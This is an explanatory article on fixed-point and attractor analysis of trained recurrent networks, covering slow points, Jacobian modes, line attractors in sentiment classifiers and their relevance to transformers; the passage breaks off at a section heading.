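# Fixed-point and attractor analysis, from recurrent networks to transformers

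## Recurrent networks, transformers and the idea of a fixed point

Fixed-point analysis is a method for explaining how a trained recurrent neural network performs its task. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and stores a constant number of values, which it updates by the same rule at each item. The analyst looks for fixed points, which are sets of values that the rule leaves unchanged, and studies how the network behaves near them. These concepts come from dynamical systems theory. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) applied them to networks that had learned simple memory and pattern-generation tasks, and worked out how each network solved its task even though nobody had designed the solution.

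Most current language models are transformers, which have a different structure. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a recurrent network applies the same function to a vector of fixed length, which must hold everything the network retains from earlier tokens. A transformer sends each token once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. Earlier tokens affect later ones only through the text itself and through keys and values, which are vectors that the layers computed and stored for the earlier tokens. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) treats transformers as dynamical systems but acknowledges that they lack the built-in evolution over time that recurrent networks have. Whether the method carries over therefore depends on what in a transformer could stand in for the recurrent network's vector.

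### States and update maps

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables together with all the rules for how they change over time. The state is the value of those variables at one moment. The set must include enough variables that the state and the current input together determine what happens next. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example of a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving left or right.

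In a basic recurrent network the state is a vector of n numbers, h = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), one for each unit. Sussillo and Barak's trained networks had between 100 and 1,000 units. The function that produces the next state is the update map, F:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, such as the vector representing the current word. The weights inside F are the same at every step. If the network reads a 500-word review to classify it as positive or negative, the first 499 words can affect the classification only through the single vector the network holds when it reaches the last word.

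A system is autonomous if its update map is the same at every step with the input held constant at some value x̄:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, x̄) = G(hₜ)

G is F with the input frozen. A network that processes language is never autonomous in use, because the words keep changing, so the analyst has to freeze the input. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) sets it to a vector of zeros. The choice of x̄ can matter a good deal. One of the networks that Sussillo and Barak trained received a constant input specifying the frequency of a wave it had to generate, and each fixed point they found existed only under its own input value. Brain circuits are also hard to treat as autonomous, since they constantly receive input from other circuits. Khona and Fiete require only "effectively autonomous" dynamics,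 meaning that over the period of interest the input should be steady and should not favour some of the candidate states over others.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A fixed point is like a place where a ball can rest in a hilly landscape. Friction brings the ball to rest at the bottom of a valley, and after a small push it rolls back. A ball balanced on a ridge is also at rest, but the slightest push sends it down one side or the other.

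A fixed point is a state h* that the update map leaves unchanged:

h* = G(h*)

A network with a single unit can show the main cases. Let G(h) = tanh(2h), where tanh is an S-shaped function, common in recurrent networks, that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. This map has three fixed points, at 0 and roughly ±0.96. From a starting value of 0.10, repeated updates give 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, and the state settles near 0.96. From −0.10 it settles near −0.96, and it stays at 0 only if it starts at exactly 0.

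The two outer fixed points are attractors. An attractor is a set A of states that nearby states approach and then stay in under repeated updates. If Gᵏ stands for k updates in a row, then for every state h close enough to A:

distance(Gᵏ(h), A) → 0 as k grows

Sussillo and Barak use "attractor" only for stable fixed points. Khona and Fiete also include closed loops, which the state circles forever, and chaotic sets, in which it never repeats. The wider definition is the usual one in mathematics. Under it, evidence that states converge on a region does not show that they come to rest there. Some fixed points, such as the value 0 in the example, are not attractors.

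The basin of attraction of A contains all the starting states from which the system ends in A:

B(A) = {h : distance(Gᵏ(h), A) → 0 as k grows}

In the one-unit network, the basin of 0.96 is all positive numbers, the basin of −0.96 is all negative numbers, and the unstable fixed point at 0 is the border between them. A claim about a basin therefore covers many starting states, but one run that ends in A shows only that its own starting state and the states it passed through belong to A's basin.

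Trained networks often make do with less than an exact fixed point. A slow point is a state that the update map changes very little:

‖G(h) − h‖ is small but not zero

If the update is tanh(h) instead of tanh(2h), the only fixed point is 0. A state of 0.10 drifts towards 0 so slowly that it is still about 0.097 after ten updates and about 0.077 after a hundred. The network has in effect stored the number for a task that lasts ten steps, but not for one that lasts a thousand. Whether a point counts as slow therefore depends on the length of the task. Sussillo and Barak argue that slow points are worth studying because few realistic tasks need infinite memory or precision, and because a very slow point may be indistinguishable from a fixed one when there is noise.

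Some tasks need a network to hold a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as the balance of favourable and unfavourable words so far. A line attractor can do this. It is a line (in practice often a curve) of neighbouring fixed points, with a number θ giving the position along it:

h*(θ) = G(h*(θ)) for every θ in some interval

An informative input pushes the state along the line, and without one the state stays where it is. Disturbances off the line die away, but those along it persist, so the state can hold a running total. The whole line is therefore the attractor, because no single point attracts its neighbours along the line.

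A small change in a network's weights can destroy an exact line attractor. In the simplest running total, hₜ₊₁ = a·hₜ + xₜ, every value of h is a fixed point under zero input if a is exactly 1. If a is 0.99, the total loses half its value in 69 steps. Khona and Fiete note that in networks with linear or nearly linear units, feedback must cancel decay precisely for a long-lived line attractor to exist. In trained networks, researchers usually find an approximate line attractor made up of slow points.

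### Motion near a fixed point

Fixed points are useful mainly because a complicated update map becomes simple in their neighbourhood. Suppose a small disturbance δ moves the state from h* to h* + δ. To a first approximation, the next state is

G(h* + δ) ≈ h* + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each component of the state on each component of the next state:

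Jᵢⱼ = ∂Gᵢ/∂hⱼ, evaluated at h*

After k updates the disturbance is approximately Jᵏδ. The eigenvectors of J make this easy to follow. An eigenvector r is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, and the corresponding eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so:

J r = λ r

A disturbance along r is therefore λᵏ times its original size after k updates. It dies out if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. If λ is close to 1, the disturbance lasts a long time, so a network near a fixed point can retain the effect of an input. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a disturbance that rotates while it shrinks or grows.

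In the one-unit example the Jacobian is a single number, the slope of tanh(2h). At 0 the slope is 2, so a small disturbance doubles with each update. At 0.96 it is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each update. A larger network can also have saddles, which are fixed points where disturbances grow in some directions and shrink in others. Sussillo and Barak found saddles with only one or a few growing directions especially informative, because such a saddle can gather states from a large region and then send them to one of two attractors. At a point on a line attractor, the eigenvalue along the line is 1 or very close to it, and the others are smaller in magnitude.

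The linear approximation is accurate only near a fixed point. Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with three fixed points. Linear equations describe its motion well near each fixed point but badly on a path that stays far from all three. An accurate list of fixed points can therefore be a poor guide to a system's normal operation if its states are usually far from those points.

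A difference in notation can mislead readers who move between fields. Many neuroscience papers, including those by Sussillo and Barak and by Vyas and colleagues, work in continuous time and write dx/dt = F(x). Their F is a rate of change, so a fixed point satisfies F(x*) = 0, and it is stable when all eigenvalues have negative real parts. In a network that updates in discrete steps, a fixed point is stable when all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. An eigenvalue of 0.5 therefore means growth in continuous time and decay in discrete time.

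### A transformer's forward pass

A transformer language model turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. Llama 3.1 8B, the open-weight model from Meta that Fernando and Guitchounts analysed, has 32 layers and represents each token position with 4,096 numbers. Larger models have broadly the same structure.

The computation begins with the embedding, a learned table that supplies one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum: every layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. In models like Llama each layer does this twice, once with attention and once with a small feed-forward network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

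r ← r + Attention(Norm(r))

r ← r + MLP(Norm(r))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it. The stream keeps the unnormalised vector, so the vector's length can change from layer to layer.

The MLP works on each position separately. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. From the normalised stream at position i, the layer computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query with the keys of all positions up to and including i, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

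αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), with j, m ≤ i

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Each layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, and another learned matrix maps their combined output back to the width of the residual stream. Information about word order enters as well, in Llama through a rotation of queries and keys that depends on position.

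After the last layer, a final normalisation and one more matrix turn the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, which also produced the attention weights above, converts these scores into probabilities. A sampling rule then picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the new token goes through the same stack of layers.

Earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. The software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the new token's column of vectors. The resulting probabilities are the same, apart from rounding, as those from a fresh pass over the full text. Each token adds one key and one value to the cache for each stored head in each layer, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size however long the text is.

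### The population view in neuroscience

The idea of treating a transformer as a dynamical system owes much to neuroscience, where researchers had long tried to explain behaviour through the responses of individual neurons and the connections between them. In the motor cortex, single-cell recordings did not settle what the neurons were doing. Vyas and colleagues recount that some investigators thought the cells represented quantities such as the velocity of the hand, while others thought they drove the muscles more directly. An alternative was to treat the activity of the whole population as one state and study how that state changes over time. Hopfield (1982) had given an early example of such an explanation in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. He connected simple on-off units so that chosen patterns of activity became stable states,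 and nearby states moved towards them. Each pattern was a memory held by the connected units together rather than by any single unit. With 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting states ended in an assigned memory, and runs that started at most five units away from a memory reached the nearest one more than 90% of the time.

Evidence from animals followed. In an experiment on mice by Inagaki and colleagues (2019), which Vyas and colleagues describe, activity in a motor area moved towards one of two stable states while the animal waited to respond, one for each direction of movement. After a brief artificial disturbance the activity usually returned. Occasionally it went over to the other state instead, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. This is stronger evidence for attractors than a picture of converging activity would be, because the experimenters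 disturbed the state and could see the consequence in behaviour. Ebitz and Hayden, in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, describe the population view as "drawing level with" the older single-neuron view. The matter is not closed: the organisers of CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a session at a neuroscience conference, still treated the two as positions in need of reconciliation. (Charles Sherrington's work on reflexes gives the single-neuron view its name.)

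Fernando and Guitchounts compare the search for individual circuits and features in neural networks to neuroscience's earlier focus on single cells, and they propose the dynamical approach as a remedy. A transformer is in some respects easier to study than a brain, because a researcher can record every internal value and alter any of them. But Hopfield attributed all his interesting results to strong backward connections between units, and contrasted his model with perceptrons, earlier networks whose connections ran mainly forward. A standard transformer's layers also run only forward within one pass.

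The equation h* = G(h*) requires a map G whose output is the same kind of object as its input, and fixed-point analysis also requires the system to apply G repeatedly. Recurrent networks meet both requirements by construction. For a transformer, we must first establish which map, if any, it applies repeatedly to the same kind of state.

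## How to find and read the fixed points of a recurrent network

The simplest way to look for fixed points is to hold the input constant and run the network until its state stops changing. As Sussillo and Barak point out, this finds only stable points. Running the update backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither approach finds saddles. Their procedure turns the search into a minimisation problem, which treats stable and unstable points alike. Golub and Sussillo (2018) released it as a software toolbox. According to its manual, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, the user supplies starting states and a constant input, and the toolbox returns the fixed points and the Jacobian at each. It works on any function that maps an input and a state to a next state, provided the software can differentiate it.

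### Recording states and choosing the input

The analyst first runs the trained network on ordinary inputs and stores the states it passes through. These states show where the network operates and serve as starting points for the search. Each stored state must include everything the network carries from one step to the next. For an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, this means two vectors, and FixedPointFinder needs both.

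The next step is to choose the constant input x̄. Sussillo and Barak trained one network on a "flip-flop" task, in which it had to remember three bits that brief input pulses set to +1 or −1. The input is zero between pulses, so zero was the natural choice. Text has no such pauses. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed sentiment networks with zero input, then repeated the analysis with the average word vector and got the same results. This was a weak check because the average vector was within 0.008 of zero.

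The choice of input can change the number of stable fixed points. With an input b, the one-unit network tanh(2h) has the update h′ = tanh(2h + b). When b = 0, it has two stable fixed points and can store one bit. When b = 0.55, it has a single fixed point, at about 0.987, and every starting state converges to it. An analyst who does not know which input represents normal operation should repeat the search under several inputs, and FixedPointFinder accepts a different input for each starting state.

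### Minimising the size of the step

The search looks for states at which one update changes little. It measures the change with

q(h) = (1/N)‖h − F(h, x̄)‖²

where N is the number of units. This is the average squared change per unit in one update, and it is zero only at a fixed point. The search leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts h, moving downhill on q.

For tanh(2h) we can do this by hand. Here q(h) = (h − tanh(2h))², which is zero at the unstable fixed point 0 and at the two stable ones, about ±0.9575 (tanh(2 × 0.9575) ≈ 0.9575). Between 0 and 0.9575, q rises to a peak of about 0.071 at h = 0.44, so a downhill search that starts at 0.3 ends at 0. The network started at 0.3 moves away from 0 and settles at 0.9575, because 0 is the boundary between its two basins of attraction. Since the search moves downhill on q instead of following the network's dynamics, it can find unstable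 points, but where it ends is not evidence about the basins.

Since q usually has many minima, the analyst runs the search from many recorded states. Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states of the flip-flop network and found 26 distinct fixed points. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, started from 10,000. For each of two rhythms, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from the average activity during the rhythm and five slightly altered copies. Six states may be enough to find a fixed point close to that activity, but not to list all of a network's fixed points.

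Even a large search can miss some fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) compares an approximate search with an exact method on a network of piecewise-linear units that has 17 fixed points. Given the same number of matrix inversions as the exact method, the approximate search generally failed to find all 17. The number of fixed points that an approximate search finds is therefore a lower bound on the number the network has.

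### Minima that are not fixed points

A downhill search stops where the gradient of q is zero. With J as the Jacobian of the update at h, the gradient is

∇q = (2/N)(I − J)ᵀ(h − F(h, x̄))

At a fixed point the last factor is zero. But the gradient can also vanish while the state is still moving, if the step s = F(h, x̄) − h satisfies sᵀJ = sᵀ. J then has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) derive the equivalent result in continuous time, where the eigenvalue is 0. Analysts also expect an eigenvalue of 1 on a line attractor, so someone who checks only the eigenvalues could mistake a false minimum for a line attractor.

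The one-unit network with b = 0.55 has such a minimum at h = −0.716. There q is 0.00007 and the slope is exactly 1, but each update raises the state by about 0.009. In a run that starts at −0.9575, the state moves slowly through this region, becomes positive after 26 updates and then quickly approaches 0.987.

The slow region is a remnant of two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, which merge and disappear when b passes 0.533. Sussillo and Barak call such a remnant a ghost. Dinc and colleagues add the condition that disturbances in every direction except the slow one die away, so that the region draws in nearby states and sends them along a single path. The time the system spends near the ghost grows as 1/√r, where r is how far the system is past the merger, so reducing r by a factor of 100 makes the delay ten times as long. A network can use a ghost as a timer, even though it never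 comes to rest there.

### Deciding which candidates to keep

The analyst must now decide how small q has to be. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted points with q below 10⁻⁸ and got similar results with other cutoffs. At a point that meets their cutoff, a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per word. If the state kept drifting in the same direction for 175 words, the average length of a review in one of their datasets, a typical unit would change by less than about 0.02.

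Cutoffs from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies define q differently. Google's *Source code for renn.rnn.fixed_points* (2020) defines q as half the total squared step, which in a network of 200 units is 100 times the mean squared step. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching* uses the total squared step, with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰.

Some researchers rank the candidates instead. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 points. This ranking always returns 100 points, even if none is slow enough for the task. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's criterion is better because it directly tests whether a linear description will be useful. It requires the step at the candidate point to be much smaller than the change the Jacobian predicts for the disturbances of interest.

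The later open-source package rnntoolkit stops when every search has either reached q below 10⁻¹² or stopped improving, or after 5,000 iterations at most. Its output can therefore include points where the search got stuck at a high value of q, so the user has to check each one.

Many searches end at the same point apart from rounding, so the analyst next merges duplicates. On a line attractor, the number of points that remain depends mostly on how many searches the analyst ran and how close two points must be to be merged, so a count of several hundred fixed points is not meaningful in itself.

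A search can also end in a region that the network never visits. By default, rnntoolkit discards points far from the starting states. Google's code can discard points that have no close neighbour among the others found, but this risks removing a genuine fixed point that is isolated. Distance alone is a crude test, because a fixed point can help explain the network's behaviour even if the state never comes near it. In Sussillo and Barak's wave-generating network, the state circled a fixed point at a distance. They still found that the linear term in the approximation was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for all 51 frequencies, and that the eigenvalues predicted the frequencies well.

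### The linear model and its time constants

With a list of points in hand, the analyst linearises F near each one, now letting the input vary as well as the state. For a small disturbance δ of the state and a small departure u of the input from x̄, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(h* + δ, x̄ + u) ≈ F(h*, x̄) + Jδ + Bu

where J is the Jacobian for the state and B the corresponding matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, both evaluated at (h*, x̄). At a fixed point F(h*, x̄) = h*, and subtracting h* from both sides leaves

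δₜ₊₁ ≈ Jδₜ + Buₜ

At a slow point the right-hand side has an extra constant, the small step that the network takes there on its own.

An input u first moves the state by Bu, and after k more updates its contribution is JᵏBu. If J has a full set of eigenvectors, this equals

JᵏBu = Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ(ℓₐᵀBu)

Each term of the sum is a mode. The input's effect through that mode changes the state along the right eigenvector rₐ. The left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of the input enters the mode. It satisfies ℓₐᵀJ = λₐℓₐᵀ and is scaled so that ℓₐᵀrₐ = 1. The eigenvalue λₐ determines how long the effect lasts. If Bu is nearly perpendicular to the left eigenvectors of the slow modes, the input can therefore move the state a long way but have almost no lasting effect.

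Eigenvalues are easier to interpret as numbers of steps. Setting the factor |λ|ᵏ equal to an exponential decay, e^(−k/τ), and taking logarithms gives the time constant

τ = 1/|ln|λ||

which is the number of updates in which a disturbance along the eigenvector shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7. For |λ| above 1 it is the number in which the disturbance grows by that factor.

| Absolute value of λ | Time constant in steps |
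|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 |

For tanh(2h), the slope of about 0.17 at the stable points gives a time constant of about 0.56 steps, so small disturbances there die out almost at once. At 0, where the slope is 2, a small disturbance grows by a factor of e in about 1.4 steps.

When the eigenvalue is near 1, the time constant is very sensitive to it. If the true eigenvalue is 0.998 rather than 0.999, the time constant is 499.5 steps, about half as long. Estimating a time constant of a thousand steps therefore requires an eigenvalue accurate to better than one part in a thousand.

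A mode's time constant does not determine whether the mode is important. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained a network on an artificial language in which "extremely" doubled the effect of the next word only. Removing a single very fast-decaying mode from the state after "extremely" destroyed the doubling. They identified this mode, which a list of the slowest modes would have left out, by comparing the displacement that "extremely" caused with the left eigenvectors.

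### Growth that the eigenvalues do not show

Even when all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, a small disturbance may become much larger before it dies out. Take

J = [0.9  5; 0  0.8]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, and the longer time constant is 9.5 steps. But a disturbance of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.8) after one update. It reaches about 13.5 times its original size after six updates, and does not fall below its original size until the 38th.

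This happens because the two right eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−50, 1), point in almost exactly opposite directions. The disturbance (0, 1) is 50 times the first plus the second. These two large components nearly cancel at the start, but the second decays faster, leaving much of the first uncancelled. A matrix whose eigenvectors are not mutually perpendicular is called non-normal, and the Jacobians of trained networks are generally non-normal.

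If the network amplifies a small disturbance 13-fold, the state may leave the region where the linear approximation is accurate before the predicted decay sets in. The analyst should therefore compute Jᵏδ for the disturbances that real inputs cause, over as many steps as the task lasts.

### Saddles, boundaries and slow regions

Of the 26 fixed points in the flip-flop network, eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single growing direction, and the other two had four growing directions and no obvious function. To see what the saddles did, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of an input pulse from 0 to its normal value of 1. As the pulse became stronger, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. This experiment links the saddle to the network's behaviour, which plotting the saddle's position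 alone could not do.

The states that flow into such a saddle can form the boundary between two basins, and *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) traces boundaries by following these states backwards from the saddle. The saddle is only one point on the boundary, which matters when choosing how to push a network from one memory to another. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025), Dabholkar and Barak studied a three-unit network in which a push straight towards the desired attractor failed, while a push of equal size in a different direction succeeded. They also constructed an oscillating system with two stable amplitudes whose boundary contained no fixed points. They locate boundaries more directly as well, by running the network from states on the line between two attractors and repeatedly halving the interval in which the outcome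 changes.

Analysts who keep only the exact fixed points can miss how a network performs its task. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it had to hold two numbers. Their search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points and two fixed points. The fixed points shaped the drift along the sheet, which Sussillo and Barak followed for 1,000 seconds of simulated time. A normal trial took only about 30 seconds, so the state hardly drifted and the network could use the whole sheet as its memory.

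### Checking the linear model against the network

The last step is to run the linear model and the full network side by side. Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state from the linear model at the nearest fixed point, and the error was around 10% of the length of the state vector. A useful baseline for this error is that of predicting no change, which may also be small if single words move the state only a little. When they ran the linear model for many steps without correction, the errors accumulated and its path diverged from the network's.

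Sussillo and Barak approximated the averaging network with linear models around 2,000 slow points, using the model for the point closest to the network's state at each time step. They chose the points with a cutoff just below 10⁻¹⁰, because a stricter one would have improved each linear model but left parts of the sheet uncovered. After each new pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous one into second place. The linear models reproduced the storage step more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, compared with 0.074 for the move.

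## What the method found in sentiment classifiers and other trained networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this procedure to networks that read a review word by word and then classify it as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network: a basic "vanilla" network, an LSTM, and two simpler gated designs, the GRU and the UGRNN. They trained each kind separately on three datasets: 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They analysed the most accurate network for each of the twelve combinations and used the LSTM trained on Yelp as their detailed example.

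### The sentiment line attractor

The LSTM's individual units show no obvious pattern of activity over a review. To study the state as a whole, the researchers collected states from 1,000 test reviews and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained network that read the same reviews spread over many more directions, so the simple structure came from training.

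During a review, the state started near the middle of this region and moved gradually towards one end for positive reviews and the other for negative ones. Words such as "amazing" and "horrible" pushed it in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly moved it. A line attractor would hold a running total this way, but the researchers also tested whether the state stays in place without input. When they ran the network with zero input from random states it had visited on test reviews, the state nearly stopped within a few steps. Their search then found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a one-dimensional curve. The curve pointed in the same direction as the readout weights, which convert the final state into a score, so the state's position along the curve largely determined the classification.

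The slowest mode at these points had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Yelp reviews averaged about 175 words. After 175 steps, a disturbance along the slowest mode keeps about 84% of its size (e^(−175/1000)), while a disturbance along a mode with a time constant of 100 keeps about 17%. Only a few modes can therefore carry information from the first words of an average review to the end.

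### What a word contributes and where the network stores it

A word x moves the state by Bx. Since the slowest eigenvalue is close to 1, the part of this effect that lasts is approximately

r₁(ℓ₁ᵀBx)

The left eigenvector ℓ₁ thus sets the amount stored, and the right eigenvector r₁ the direction of storage. The two eigenvectors can point in different directions, as a two-unit example shows:

J = [1  0.5; 0  0.5]

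The slow mode has eigenvalue 1, with r₁ = (1, 0) and ℓ₁ = (1, 1), so the line attractor runs along the first axis. A push of (0, 1) is at right angles to the line, but it becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0), so the network stores all of it. A push of (1, −1) initially moves the state along the line, but its effect fades to zero because ℓ₁ᵀ(1, −1) = 0. In both cases, judging the lasting effect only from the immediate movement along the line would give the wrong answer.

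In the LSTM, ℓ₁ᵀBx was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and near zero for neutral words. This held at fixed points all along the curve. The right eigenvector r₁ pointed along the curve, so the network stored each word's contribution as a shift in its running total. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the networks mainly count positive and negative words.

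The supplement shows an exception, an unstable oscillation in the vanilla network trained on Yelp. The linear approximation was also much less accurate than the full LSTM at classifying whole reviews, presumably because its errors accumulate from step to step. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the lower accuracy came from the approximation rather than from linearity itself.

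Counting words is also nearly enough for this task. A bag-of-words model, which adds up one learned weight per word and ignores word order, scored 88.53% on IMDB and beat all four recurrent networks. On Yelp it scored 93.37%, against 95.84% for the GRU. The line attractor can account for an accuracy of about 93% on Yelp, but the GRU must have been doing something more to gain the other 2.5 points or so.

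### Negation and intensifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for this additional mechanism in the Yelp GRU. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to roughly the level of the bag-of-words model. The GRU was therefore using word order, which has no effect on a running total of separate words.

To handle "not good", the network has to change the effect of "good" after reading "not". In the equations, B must therefore depend on the state. The researchers measured how much B changed after each of the 10,000 most common words. Large changes followed "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as expected, but also "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

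Negators such as "not" and intensifiers such as "extremely" push the state off the line attractor, and it returns over the next five to ten steps. Until it does, positive and negative words both have stronger effects on the score after "extremely" and weaker effects after "not". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in these displacements, with negators in one part of the plane and intensifiers in another. The average time constants along the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens.

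The vanilla network had no clear set of such directions and hardly responded to "not" or "extremely". In the GRU, the displacements matter to the computation but lie along directions with little variance, so an analyst who looked only at the two largest principal components of the states could easily have missed the mechanism.

### Predictions and interventions

The left eigenvectors gave predictions about single words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested their analysis by altering the network's state and input. At every step, they removed the part of the GRU's state that lay in the three main modifier directions. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they shuffled the words, but in their example reviews the network still added up ordinary positive and negative words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the GRU needs the modifier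 directions to process context.

Training also placed the GRU's initial state far from the line, and this displacement had the same effect as an intensifier, so the first words of a review should count for more. When the researchers removed the displacement, the network classified 68 fewer test reviews correctly, a drop of 0.17%. Removing two random directions made no difference.

The last words of a review also count for more, but for a different reason. Each positive or negative word has a large immediate effect on the score. This effect takes about 50 tokens to settle to its lasting value, and a review may end before then. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review removed this emphasis and reduced the number of correct classifications by 20, or 0.05%. Accuracy stayed almost unchanged after 50 steps without information, which also supports the long memory that the eigenvalues imply.

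The researchers then used what they had learned to extend a bag-of-words model, adding modifier words whose effects decay exponentially and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU. These effects are sufficient to explain most of the GRU's advantage, but this result alone doesn't show that the GRU uses them, so the experiments on its state are important.

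### How the labels shape the attractor

If a network stores running totals, the number of totals should depend on what it has to classify. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) tested this on networks that classify text by topic, star rating or emotion. They call a point fixed if it stays approximately still for about the length of a typical text, so their manifolds consist of slow points.

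| Labels | Example | Shape of the slow manifold |
|---|---|---|
| N separate classes | News topics | Simplex with N − 1 dimensions: a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four |
| Ordered classes | Reviews with one to five stars | Roughly a plane |
| N independent labels | Emotions in a comment | N-dimensional hypercube: a square for two labels |

With three separate classes, the network needs only two dimensions because the final softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the output. When the labels are independent, each is predicted from its own score, so the network needs a total for each one.

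Networks trained to predict star ratings used two dimensions, corresponding roughly to sentiment and intensity, rather than a single line from bad to good. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars.

Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from the training data. They counted how often each word appeared in each class and used a singular value decomposition to find how many directions accounted for most of the variation in these counts. For star ratings, two directions explained more than 95% of the variation. The number of dimensions also depended on the training procedure, since strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, could reduce it and weak regularisation could increase it.

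### Decisions that depend on context

Neuroscientists have used the same approach on networks trained to perform laboratory tasks. In one task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to add up. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) cites Mante and colleagues (2013) among several groups whose networks learned two line attractors, one for each possible cue, for this task or its two-choice version. In Qian and Pehlevan's own networks, the cue first sent the state to one of two regions, and the relevant signal then moved it along the line there.

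Driscoll and colleagues (2024) found that trained networks reuse dynamical motifs where possible. These motifs are building blocks such as fixed-point attractors and closed loops. Because networks reuse them, an analyst who has understood a motif once can recognise it elsewhere.

### Exact line attractors are fragile

An exact line attractor is so sensitive to the weights that it seems a poor explanation for a network that learned its weights by noisy training. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) accept that this sensitivity exists. When they randomly changed the weights of a six-unit model with a ring of fixed points, which can store an angle, the ring broke up into 2 to 12 isolated fixed points.

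Their reply is that something useful survives. Suppose a smooth system has a bounded manifold of fixed points, such as a ring, and disturbances away from it die out at a rate clearly above zero. A theorem by Fenichel then guarantees that, after a small enough change to the system, a manifold of the same shape remains close to the original. It still attracts nearby states, but states on it now drift slowly. If v is the highest speed of this drift, the average error in the stored value after time t is at most

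t × v

For example, if a stored angle drifts by at most 0.0005 radians per step, the average error after 256 steps is at most 0.128 radians, or about 7 degrees. The original fixed points no longer exist, but the network can still do a task of that length.

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to remember an angle or to track a changing one, and every solution they found had a slow manifold of this kind. On the tracking task, which lasted 256 steps in training, the memory errors stayed within the theoretical bound. Over much longer runs, networks that had performed equally well differed in accuracy. Most had a few stable fixed points on the ring, so the stored angle eventually drifted to the nearest one, and networks with fewer fixed points made larger errors. The reply therefore supports approximate line attractors as an explanation of memory over the length of the task, but not of memory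 that lasts indefinitely. The theorem also doesn't rule out solutions that are far from any continuous attractor.

### Networks with equal performance can work differently

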